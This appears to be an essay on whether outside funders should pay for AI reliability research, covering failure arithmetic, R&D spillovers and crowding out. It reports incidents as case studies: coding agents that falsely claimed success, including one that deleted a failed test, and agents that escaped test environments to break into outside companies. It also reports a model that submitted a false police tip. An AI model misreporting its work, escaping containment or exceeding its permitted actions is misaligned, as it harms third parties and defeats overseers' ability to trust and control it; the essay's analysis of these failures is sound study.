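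In the model, repair also makes a product safer only slowly. The chance that a fault with failure rate r is still hidden after N uses and strikes on the next one is r × e^(−rN). This chance is highest, at about 0.37/N, for a fault that strikes once in N uses. The company has probably fixed the more common faults already, and the rarer ones hardly ever strike. After 100 million uses, a product that started with 1,000 different faults would therefore fail at most about once in 270,000 uses. A company that relies on repair alone needs ten times as many uses to guarantee each extra nine of reliability, so lowering that ceiling to a tenth would take a billion uses.

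### What the model takes for granted

These figures favor repair because they are based on the assumptions that somebody notices the first failure, that engineers can trace and remove its cause, and that the failure is survivable. They also don't account for differences between uses or for new models, which can bring back old faults.

If people report only 1% of failures, a fault occurs 100 times on average before the company hears about it. If each repair also has only a 50% chance of working, the fault occurs 200 times on average before the company fixes it. In a product with a million uses a day, a 60-day delay adds another 600 failures from a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

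Some faults persist long after developers learn of them. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the research group Transluce's own work, so the rate may differ elsewhere. But developers must have noticed a fault this common long ago, so either they don't know how to remove it or they have put other things first.

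### A flattering chatbot, withdrawn in five days

Repair worked about as well as anyone could hope in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Having so many users helped the company find the fault quickly, but it also exposed a huge number of people to the fault before it was fixed.

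OpenAI had foreseen the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. Its staff had discussed it for some time, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its published guidelines for model behaviour had a section on avoiding it. Ren and colleagues had included a sycophancy test in their 2024 study, but OpenAI ran no such test before the release. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because users in a small trial liked it.

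OpenAI had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users' approval therefore probably helped to create the fault that their feedback later helped to expose. Another grant to measure sycophancy would not have helped unless OpenAI had used the results. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour.

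The fix was easy because a better version already existed. A company can't fix a fault by going back to an earlier model that also has it.

### Break-ins that went unnoticed for months

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face lasted five days. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an OpenAI agent being tested used a previously unknown flaw in its test environment to reach the open internet, then broke into several outside computers on its way to Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a hack that many agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. In a summary published a day later, Greenblatt (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the board between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI disclosed the break-in within two weeks of July 13.

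The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found that its Claude models had broken into three companies during testing. The earliest break-in dated from April, and Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had noticed any of the three. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set in which the models also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, in the omitted set.

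Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. An automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for an AI model to review, and the search found no further cases as serious. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by a single outside partner, whose environment was connected to the internet by mistake. An average across all the transcripts, about one incident in 120 million, would have hidden the far higher failure rate in those conditions.

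Anthropic had also foreseen part of this. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blames poor security and two traits of the models, both of which it had described in documents accompanying earlier releases. One was motivated reasoning, which may have led the models to explain away signs that they had reached the real internet. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had been monitoring its staff's use of agents, but for tests it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had relied largely on one layer of protection, the setup of the test environment.

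Within about a month, Anthropic had built a system that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, and written rules for outside testers. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies slowed some releases or paused some training, though neither stopped. METR wanted a more permanent system. According to The Decoder, it had recently documented dozens of other incidents across all the major developers, and it urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

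### A false tip about a murder

During a test on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder, and the model filled in the form as if it might know something about the case (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later. The date of discovery comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a blog post that draws on police statements and press reports. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay. A spam filter had caught the tip, so no detective saw it.

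Anthropic had thought about the general danger before the test. It told the model not to log in, make purchases or "submit anything destructive", but did not forbid it to submit forms. Novaknown also relays reports that the company's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US government form, 19 of them in August, while the false tip was still undiscovered. If the reports are right, faster detection in July might have prevented most of them.

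Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false tip with three other kinds of misbehaviour, such as getting around a fee to reach data, and calls their real-world impact minimal. The company has changed its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That should prevent such accidents in tests, but the company can't rely on the same precaution for customers, who still use agents on the live web.

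### Why start early?

Predicting the failures did little good in these cases, because the companies were not checking for them where they happened. Prediction could still be worth paying for if some problems become much more expensive to fix later, or if fixes take years to develop.

Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the internet as a technology that was not designed for security at the start. Users still face the resulting security problems because so many systems now depend on the original protocols. Adding protection late costs more than including it from the beginning, and is sometimes impossible.

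Hendrycks and Mazeika support this with an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They attribute it to a report for the US Department of Defense that drew on several technologies. The report they cite, F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller's *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition* (1984), mentions only aircraft in its title. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't explain how the decisions were counted or which stages count as early.

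The case for starting early is stronger without the figure, which would be a poor guide to AI even if it were accurate for aircraft. A manufacturer can't easily reshape the wings of an aircraft it has delivered, but an AI company can replace a model in months. The figure also wouldn't show that 75% of accidents come from early decisions, or that researchers could tell in advance which decisions mattered.

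Anthropic's training problems are more relevant. Its models learn partly by trial and error on many practice tasks, and a badly designed task can reward a model for cheating. In February 2026 the company noticed signs of this in a training run and discarded three days of work. By spring, staff were creating tasks faster than they could check them, and the software behind the tasks had become messy. In April Anthropic froze all changes for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. The two problems were not identical, but the difference between three days and a month suggests that delays can grow when faults accumulate.

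Anthropic also tested what its precautions might have prevented. It deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating, then put it in simulations that resembled the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated computers. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several models that Anthropic sells. A training set of faulty tasks exaggerates the danger, and the company was in effect judging its own work. Still, experiments like this are rare, and studying incidents can't replace them because prevented failures never become incidents. The result shows that preventive work can help, but not that outsiders need to fund it.

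Research done early can also produce results that are ready when a crisis comes. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Their example is anomaly detection, which means spotting unusual inputs and behaviour. Researchers started working on it years ago, so the methods may be simple and reliable enough to write into regulations when politicians suddenly want to regulate.

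The response to the July break-ins supports this only in part. Anthropic built its blocking system within weeks, so a company can apparently wait to build some tools until it needs them. But at the end of August, Anthropic still had not established whether its models knew they were on the real internet, and it expected to need to solve a wide range of other alignment problems. A fault that occurs once a week will occur about four more times if engineers can devise a fix in a month, but about 260 more times if the underlying science takes five years. Earlier research can therefore speed up the repair even when it doesn't prevent the first incident.

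### Why wait?

Researchers who try to predict failures can spend years on the wrong ones, such as models repeating popular misconceptions, which later models largely stopped doing. People also find new uses for a product. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI admitted that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. It concluded that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps show what matters.

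Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents built on six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. Anyone relying on the tests alone would have overestimated how often these agents go wrong in real work, and might have funded work on a problem the tests had partly created.

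How much a wrong guess matters depends on what the failure would cost. Suppose a $1 million project has a 10% chance of preventing a particular fault. If the fault is common, the first failure would do $10,000 of damage and repair would follow at once, the project saves an average of only $1,000. The funder should wait. But if the fault strikes once in a billion uses and would do $10 billion of damage, the average saving over 100 million uses is

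10% × 9.5% × $10 billion = $95 million

The project would be worth its cost even if its chance of success were only slightly above 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and the chance of success may be even lower for a failure nobody has seen. But they show why the same funder could sensibly wait for one kind of failure and prepare for another.

Waiting for failures to appear also costs a company less when the first failure harms outsiders, such as Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police. A carmaker usually has to pay for its own recalls, but an AI company may learn from an accident on someone else's computers.

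### Should some failures be allowed to happen?

After the Hugging Face break-in, a more radical case for waiting appeared. When people see AI misbehave, they pay more attention to AI risk, and companies and governments do more about it. If researchers prevent small failures, they remove these warnings. People then worry less, safety efforts fall, and the world may end up about as safe as it would have been without the research. Unlike the idea that company spending tends towards an equilibrium, this argument applies even to research that no company would have done.

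The stronger form of the argument implies that preventing small failures can be slightly harmful. It rests on a distinction between AI systems that could not take over the world and later systems that could. An incident with the weaker systems might be serious but leave people in control, and it might frighten governments into signing a treaty. With the later systems, a safety failure could be the takeover itself, with no further warning. If safety would otherwise be too weak by then, the earlier incidents are the best chance to change course.

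Even on this view, funders should support ambitious alignment research, political advocacy and ways to verify treaties, none of which makes warnings much rarer. They should also want strong safeguards once a takeover becomes possible.

Whether reliability research lowers the overall risk of catastrophe depends partly on how likely warnings are to lead to action. As a rough example, suppose that without the research, five warnings would come before any catastrophe, each would have a 10% chance of leading to a treaty or law, and such a measure would halve the risk. The chance of getting at least one measure is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If research prevents two of the warnings, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. The research must then cut the risk of catastrophe directly by about 8% to make up for the loss. If each warning has only a 1% chance of leading to action, a direct cut of about 1% is enough.

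Even terrible warnings do not always lead to action. The 737 MAX kept flying after its first fatal crash. After the events of July 2026, AI companies slowed down in places and many of their staff signed a letter about pacing the technology, but development continued. Too many alarms can also make people ignore them. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this alarm fatigue and list it among the ordinary causes of accidents.

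People can also act without a warning. In April 2026, three months before it knew about any of the break-ins, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It had decided that its new Mythos model would attract well-resourced attackers and that its defences were not keeping up. But Anthropic was protecting itself, and a government might need a much bigger shock before it agreed to a treaty.

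The argument also assumes that there are too few failures to learn from. In 2026 there seem to have been plenty, but too few people noticed them. No one could learn from the January break-in until August. Research that finds, counts and explains failures produces more warnings, so the argument supports funding work like METR's investigation and Transluce's study of coding agents.

Preventing minor incidents may not deprive the public of many major warnings. When a minor incident leads a company to fix the underlying problem, a larger incident becomes less likely too. Letting the minor incident happen could therefore prevent the more frightening warning that the argument relies on. Each of these incidents also has victims, who may not think that educating the public justified the harm.

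The effect of preventing a failure depends on how researchers do it. A better-sealed test environment stops a reckless model from reaching the internet but leaves it just as reckless, so the public loses a warning while the danger remains. Training that makes the model less reckless also removes the warning, but it removes some of the danger too. The argument about lost warnings is therefore a reasonable objection to containment alone, at least while AI systems are too weak to do irreparable harm. It has little to do with most reliability research, which addresses failures too minor to prompt a treaty, such as a chatbot inventing a shop's opening hours.

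## Who benefits when reliability research is published?

Once somebody has worked out how to stop chatbots from making up opening hours, any AI company could use the method at little extra cost. If the inventor publishes it, rival companies and their customers benefit without paying for it. A company that looks only at its own profits will ignore those benefits when it decides how much research to do.

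This is the strongest general argument for outside funding. It applies best to benchmarks, testing methods and techniques that work on many models. It applies much less to a fix that suits only one company's product, because that company already receives most of the benefit.

### Why companies produce too little knowledge

The economist Richard Nelson made the case for basic research in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow extended it to invention in general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow gave three reasons to expect private companies to do too little research. Research is risky, and nobody will insure a company against a failed project, because insurance would weaken the company's incentive to succeed. The inventor can't collect all the benefit. And knowledge costs the same to produce however many people use it, so any price above the cost of passing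 it on will keep some people from using it.

Selling knowledge is also difficult. If a company offers a rival a secret method of reducing hallucination, the rival can't judge what the method is worth until it has seen it, and by then it has the method for free. Patents help only a little. Arrow imagines somebody discovering that a metal resists high heat. Every product that relied on this property would owe the discoverer something, as would every chemist who went on to test similar metals, and no patent system could track all those debts. Similarly, nobody could charge for the discovery that benchmarks reward guessing.

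Suppose a reliability method would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $4 million to each of five AI companies. It is worth $20 million in total, but no company will develop it alone. An outside funder who paid for it and published it would create $10 million of net value.

If the method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $12 million to each of the five companies, any of them would develop it without help. If they all worked in secret, they would spend $50 million in total, and a grant for published research would save $40 million of that. But if the first company would have published the method anyway, the grant would add nothing. Spillovers therefore don't prove that a particular project needs outside money.

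Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose results are useful mainly to other researchers. He concluded that governments or other nonprofit bodies should pay for some of it. Nelson had argued that universities and public laboratories should usually do this work, because they are more used to publishing everything they find.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of the original argument. But his study of the transistor had changed his mind about one point, his partial belief that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses. A team at Bell Laboratories had built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and William Shockley's effort to explain it led to new physics and a Nobel Prize. Nelson puts computer science among the fields where people seek deep understanding to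 solve practical problems. In such fields, a company may be the first to see the most interesting puzzles. AI companies, for example, now see failures in their own records that nobody else can study.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause would not solve this problem. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, supports strong liability for AI companies but points out that safety research is a public good: one company's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others, and it is hard to stop others from using it. Liability gives a company a reason to make its own model safer, but no reward for a discovery that makes a rival's model safer. Weil suggests supporting such research with prizes, subsidies and charitable funding.

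### How large are the spillovers?

When a company does research, companies that use similar technology learn from it, but companies that sell similar products lose customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these two effects in data on US companies. They found that the benefit from learning was much larger than the harm from lost customers, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the company that paid for the research.

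Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 on 1,985 companies. They judged how close two companies' technologies were from the kinds of patents they held, and how directly they competed from the industries they sold in. They then estimated how each company's sales and market value changed when similar companies or competitors did more research. For a typical company, with sales of 2.345 times its accumulated research spending, the returns are

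social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

The 0.015 measures how much a company's own research raises its output, and the 0.231 measures how much that research helps companies with similar technology. The 0.086 measures the damage to competitors' market value. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of this damage reflects lost output rather than lower prices. On these figures, another dollar of research adds about 58 cents a year to total output, while the company that paid for it gains about 14 cents. Roughly three-quarters of those 14 cents is business taken from competitors.

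Publicly funded research may do better still. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) report that each dollar of accumulated US federal research outside defence returned between $1.40 and $2.10. To estimate this, they looked for changes in agencies' research budgets that had little to do with the state of the economy, then followed productivity for up to 15 years. Defence research had no measurable effect on productivity over the same period. They also describe a study of 22 universities by Babina and colleagues, in which researchers who lost federal money published less and took out more patents as private money replaced it. This is fairly direct evidence that the source of funding affects how much research becomes public.

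None of these figures applies directly to a grant for AI reliability. They are averages over everything from drugs to semiconductors, and the calculation by Lucking and colleagues treats all companies as alike. They also measure economic output, so they leave out disasters that were averted and would count research that made AI more powerful and more dangerous as a pure gain. Still, the estimates show that spillovers from research are usually large, which makes it hard to believe that they are negligible for AI.

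Companies do a lot of research despite the spillovers. According to *R and D is a huge externality*, a forum post about this puzzle, the American private sector spends $463 billion a year on research and development, compared with $138 billion from the public sector. This spending is consistent with Arrow's argument, which implies only that companies do less research than would be best for society.

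The benefits also cross borders. *Spillovers from Science* (Martin, 2026) summarises a new measure that traces the value of patents back to the academic papers they build on. The United States keeps nearly 70% of the patent value that its science creates, South Korea keeps 30%, and most other countries keep less than 20%. A government outside the United States that funds reliability research may therefore mostly help foreign companies, but that is no drawback for a charity that cares about users everywhere.

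### What companies keep and what outsiders can publish

Knowledge has spillovers only if it leaves the organisation that produced it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and three colleagues list information that outsiders can't get from AI companies, including records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust models, and internal test results. The table adds the kinds of work outsiders can do and publish.

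| Knowledge | Who usually has it | Why it stays private or spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations and incident reports | The company | They contain private details and could help people who sue |
| Training data and internal tests | The company | They are expensive to make and useful to rivals |
| Filters built for one product | The company | They are little use anywhere else |
| Benchmarks and testing methods | Companies and outsiders | Buyers trust a test more if others can check it |
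| General techniques | Companies and outsiders | They work on many models |
| Negative results | Mostly outsiders, if anyone publishes them | Few companies want to advertise what failed |

A grant to a university to develop a filter that only one chatbot needs would subsidize that chatbot's maker. By contrast, a negative result showing that a promising method doesn't work earns its authors little but can save every developer from trying the same thing.

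Accounts of failures can be just as useful to rivals. Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins after OpenAI disclosed the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI gained nothing from that discovery, and outsiders could not have found the break-ins because they had no access to the records.

### Who publishes, and about what?

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI produced from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An AI model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

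The universities published the equivalent of 3,578 papers, compared with the companies' 1,527, but the companies' papers averaged about 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the top four universities combined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the universities. A few companies therefore have a lot of influence over which problems the field considers important.

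Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses, to see what the companies' focus on alignment and pre-release testing left out. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched. None of the papers on how AI influences people's behaviour dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots. Only four papers in the whole database dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies rely on both.

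The last two columns of this table divide the counts by each group's total output.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucination and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
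| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, but about misinformation only about a third as often. One would expect this if companies respond to customers, because a hallucination annoys the person who pays for the chatbot, while a phishing email harms somebody else.

The counts are small, though, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including those that have nothing to do with safety, so it understates the share of their safety research that covers these topics. The database also has gaps, including a lack of proper data on one of OpenAI's best-known papers, which had about 13,000 citations. And a company may study a problem thoroughly without publishing anything, so Strauss and colleagues can show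 that the public knows little about these risks, but not that the companies know little.

Some evidence suggests that companies have become more secretive. They seem to have published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues mention a news report that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons, but the drop may also reflect its shift from pure research to building products. Their data stop in March 2025, before agents became widespread. Since then, companies have published detailed accounts of some serious failures, such as the break-ins of 2026, so they may be sharing more about accidents even if they share less about methods.

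### From a paper to a product

Temperature scaling shows how cheaply a reliability method can spread. Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University published it in 2017, after finding that modern neural networks were often overconfident. It was a simpler version of a method that John Platt of Microsoft had published in 1999. A network that chooses between two answers gives each a score, and its confidence in the higher one is

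confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the difference between the scores and T is the "temperature", normally 1. If d is 4, the confidence is 98%. Suppose that such answers are right only 88% of the time. Setting T to 2 lowers the stated confidence to 88% and leaves the choice of answer unchanged. A developer needs only some labelled examples to find the best value of T.

Nobody could have made much money by selling a formula this short. Anyone can now use it, and the free software library scikit-learn includes it. But it is hard to tell how many commercial products use it, because companies rarely explain how they calibrate their models. The formula works on numerical scores, so it can't directly correct a chatbot that expresses its confidence in words.

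Adversarial training has reached products less directly. Researchers at Google described it in 2014, and a team at MIT made it much stronger in 2017. The developer finds the small change to each training example that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to get the altered example right. This slows training and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, and customers notice accuracy more than resistance to attack. Chatbot makers use a looser version, in which testers try to make a model fail and developers then revise it. They might well have done this without the papers, since software companies have long hired people to attack their own products.

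The clearest example of a company benefiting from published research is direct preference optimisation, a method for training a model on people's preferences. Stanford researchers published it in May 2023, and less than a year later, in April 2024, Meta named it as one of the methods behind its Llama 3 models. Companies could already train on preferences in a more complicated way, so the new method may have made training cheaper more than it improved the models' behaviour. Outsiders know that Meta used it only because Meta disclosed it.

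### Volvo's free seat belt

Volvo is the best-known company to give away a safety invention. According to the popular story, it invented the three-point seat belt in 1959 and opened the patent because the belt had "more value as a free life saving tool than something to profit from". The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced those words to a 2013 article on a British car website, so they don't come from Volvo's managers in 1959.

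Volvo seems to have let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt design, but accounts differ about when. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* (2009) says it did so immediately, while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to place the decision around 1963. The American patent didn't exist until July 1962.

Three-point belts also existed before Volvo's. According to The New Economy's *How Nils Bohlin invented the three-point safety belt*, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven had applied for an American patent on a combined shoulder and lap belt in 1951. DeHaven was the Cornell researcher whose crash studies informed Ford's safety campaign. In Sweden, the state power company Vattenfall had asked carmakers for belts after accidents among its staff increased. The carmakers showed little interest because they thought belts would frighten customers, so two Vattenfall engineers designed one.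 *The Seat Belt*, a history of that work, reports that the engineers drew on American research and that their belt became the most widely used in Europe.

Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin improved the geometry of the three-point seat belt. His belt formed a V with its point low beside the seat, and it stayed in position during a crash. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the office was unsure whether to grant a patent because another three-point belt already existed.

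The true story supports outside funding better than the legend does, because Volvo built on knowledge from a university and a state-owned company, neither of which sold cars. It also shows that a company can benefit from giving a design away, since Volvo gave up royalties but gained a lasting reputation for safety. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* estimates that the belt has saved at least a million lives. Opening the patent must have saved fewer, because rivals could otherwise have paid Volvo or developed one of the other designs, and because a free design didn't make people wear their belts.

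### Would the knowledge spread anyway?

AI companies have similar reasons to publish. Researchers want credit for their work, and a company that forbids publication may struggle to hire them. Papers also attract attention. Strauss and colleagues think published work on training models with feedback helped make OpenAI and Anthropic prominent. One of the founding papers on learning from human preferences had authors from OpenAI and DeepMind, and rival developers later used the approach in their own assistants.

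These motives favour some results over others. An impressive new method helps a company recruit, whereas a list of ways a popular product fails gives material to competitors, journalists and lawyers. Companies will therefore tend to publish less about failures than society would want, even if they publish many papers.

Rivals can also learn without papers. Arrow noted that using information in a product reveals at least part of that information, and that people take knowledge with them when they change jobs. AI researchers often move between companies and universities. If a method leaks within a few months, publishing it brings its benefits forward by only a few months. But some kinds of knowledge leak much more easily than others. A competitor can copy a chatbot's tendency to decline to answer by studying its replies, but can't see which methods the chatbot's maker tried and abandoned, or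 how often the chatbot fails in a billion conversations.

Shared standards and confidential reporting schemes can also spread fixes. A company can meet a standard without knowing how its rivals do so, and a reporting scheme like the one NASA runs for pilots can pass on warnings without naming anyone. Someone still has to set up and run these schemes, which raises the same public-good problem. They are a good use of outside money and don't require companies to reveal their best methods.

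The most serious objection to publishing is that a detailed description of a jailbreak, or of the filter meant to stop it, may help criminals before developers have responded. Researchers can reduce this risk by telling developers first and publishing the details later, or by publishing failure rates without the prompts that caused them. The risk is much smaller for work on calibration, consistency or hallucination, where nobody is trying to make the system fail. Publication can also help developers build more capable models, which is a separate risk.

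### How a benchmark can change what companies do

A benchmark can make it profitable for a company to fix faults by letting buyers see the improvement. Suppose a company could halve the rate of some fault for $5 million, and would earn $20 million in extra profit if buyers could see the improvement. If they can't see it, they won't switch, and the company has no commercial reason to spend the money. Now suppose a university publishes a trusted test for $300,000, and the results convince only a third of those buyers. The improvement is then worth about $6.7 million to the company, so the $300,000 test leads it to spend $5 million on reliability.

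Most of the extra profit in this example might come at rivals' expense, as in the estimates by Lucking and colleagues. That competition is useful here because it gives rivals a reason to fix the same fault. As with crash ratings, the test works best when it comes from outside the company. Buyers would suspect a company of choosing questions that suited its own product, and its rivals would be reluctant to use its test.

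A public test can also save developers effort by letting them compare methods on the same problems and drop those that don't work. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) makes a similar point about government support for computing, arguing that open research guides and complements the research companies do for their own products.

A benchmark changes a company's behaviour only if somebody the company cares about uses the results. Buyers may ignore a test of whether an AI system harms strangers, in which case regulators, insurers or journalists would have to act on it. If companies already know about a fault and can't fix it, a new score will give them more reason to fix it but won't show them how.

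Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Strauss and colleagues warn that the next model's training data almost certainly includes the test questions, and that a test made from known failures reveals little about new ones. Someone has to keep writing new questions, rerunning the tests and checking for leaked answers. Academics get little credit for this work, but a commercial tester such as Artificial Analysis may do it as part of its business, so a funder should find out whether anyone is already paying for it.

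## Does outside funding add to company spending or replace it?

A funder who finds that a company already pays for similar research still has to guess what the company will do after the grant. The company might cut its own budget, carry on as before, or spend more because the outside work made its own work more useful.

Economists have seen all of these responses to research subsidies in other industries. Grants to established companies have sometimes replaced private money dollar for dollar, while grants to university scientists and start-ups short of cash seem to have added more. Nobody seems to have measured how AI companies respond, so a funder has to reason from these older cases and the details of each project.

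### The arithmetic of a grant

Let g be the size of a grant and c the crowding-out rate, which is the amount others cut from their own spending for each dollar granted. Total spending on the research then rises by

g(1 − c)

If c is negative, others spend more than before, and the grant crowds money in.

| c | Change in others' spending | Research added by a $10 million grant | Cost of each added dollar |
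|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −$8 million | $2 million | $5.00 |
| 0.1 | −$1 million | $9 million | $1.11 |
| −0.3 | +$3 million | $13 million | $0.77 |

When c is 0.8, the new research must be worth five times its cost for the funder to break even. But the company still has the $8 million it saved. If it spends that money on other safety work, c is 0.8 for the topic but close to 0 for safety research as a whole. If it spends the money on making its models more powerful, a funder who worries about AI risk may count that as a loss.

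The formula counts dollars, not discoveries. If the company keeps working on the same problem in parallel, c is 0, but the grant has bought only an earlier answer, which is worth

benefit per month × months gained

If a fault costs users $2 million a month, a $10 million project that fixes it six months before companies would have is worth $12 million. If the project fixes it only two months early, it is worth $4 million and should not have gone ahead. Removing a 1-in-100,000 monthly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is worth $10 million a month, so even a six-week lead would pay for the project. These benefits begin only when companies adopt the result, so a paper published six months early gains nothing if nobody reads it for six months.

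### Why a company might offset a grant completely

The forum post that put the impact of commercially motivated safety work near zero uses a simple model in which a company can spend money on safety or on capabilities. Safety work earns money by protecting the company's brand and heading off lawsuits and regulation, but each extra dollar earns less than the one before. The company keeps spending on safety until the next dollar would earn more in capabilities.

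Invented numbers show how this cancels out a grant. Suppose S million dollars of safety research earns the company 40√S million dollars, and an extra dollar spent on capabilities always earns $2. An extra dollar of safety research earns 20/√S dollars, which equals $2 when S is 100, so the company spends $100 million. Now a foundation pays for $10 million of research that the company can use just as well as its own. With $110 million of research, the last dollar earns only $1.91, so the company cuts its own budget to $90 million. This brings the total back to $100 million, and c is 1.

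Real companies don't adjust this smoothly, but c could still be high on average. A company might ignore 19 outside projects that cost $1 million each, then cancel a $20 million project of its own because of the twentieth.

The result depends on the company treating outside work as a perfect substitute for its own. If only 30% of the foundation's research serves the company's commercial purposes, the company cuts $3 million and c is 0.3. In this model, the crowding-out rate is the share of the outside work that the company would have paid for itself. Consistent with this, *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) notes that work on aligning AI has commercial value as well as safety value, and recommends that governments and other public-interest funders support specifically the kinds that reduce accidents or misuse.

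What outside funding adds also depends on who does the work. A company can't produce an independent test of its own product, so it has no spending on independent tests to cut when somebody else pays for one. People at a medical school may also know things about dangerous advice that no AI company's staff know.

Published tools can make c negative. Suppose the $10 million grant produces free testing software that makes every dollar of the company's safety research 10% more productive. With the same invented numbers, the company's best budget rises from $100 million to $110 million, so c is −1. The benchmark in the earlier example, which cost $300,000 and led a company to spend $5 million, would have a c of about −17.

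But a company that only wants to reach a fixed standard, like the ones Critch imagined, would spend less. The free software would let it reach that standard for $91 million instead of $100 million, so c would be about 0.9. Whether tools raise or lower company spending therefore depends on whether companies still profit from reliability beyond the minimum they need.

The forum post contains no data on how companies have responded to grants. It also concedes that the political advocacy it recommends has an equilibrium of its own, because technology companies would probably lobby harder if donors gave more to their opponents. It expects the advocates to come out ahead anyway, partly because the public distrusts the companies. That may be right, but it means a funder has to compare two rates of offsetting instead of assuming that the alternative to reliability research has none. (The post's other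 argument, about lost warnings, would apply even if c were 0.)

### When governments paid companies to do research

Since the 1960s, economists have tested whether outside funding crowds out company spending, mostly by studying government research contracts and grants. David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 33 sets of results in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* and found that public money replaced private money on balance in 11 of them.

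| What the researchers studied | Results reviewed | Results showing net replacement |
|---|---|---|
| US companies or their divisions | 12 | 7 |
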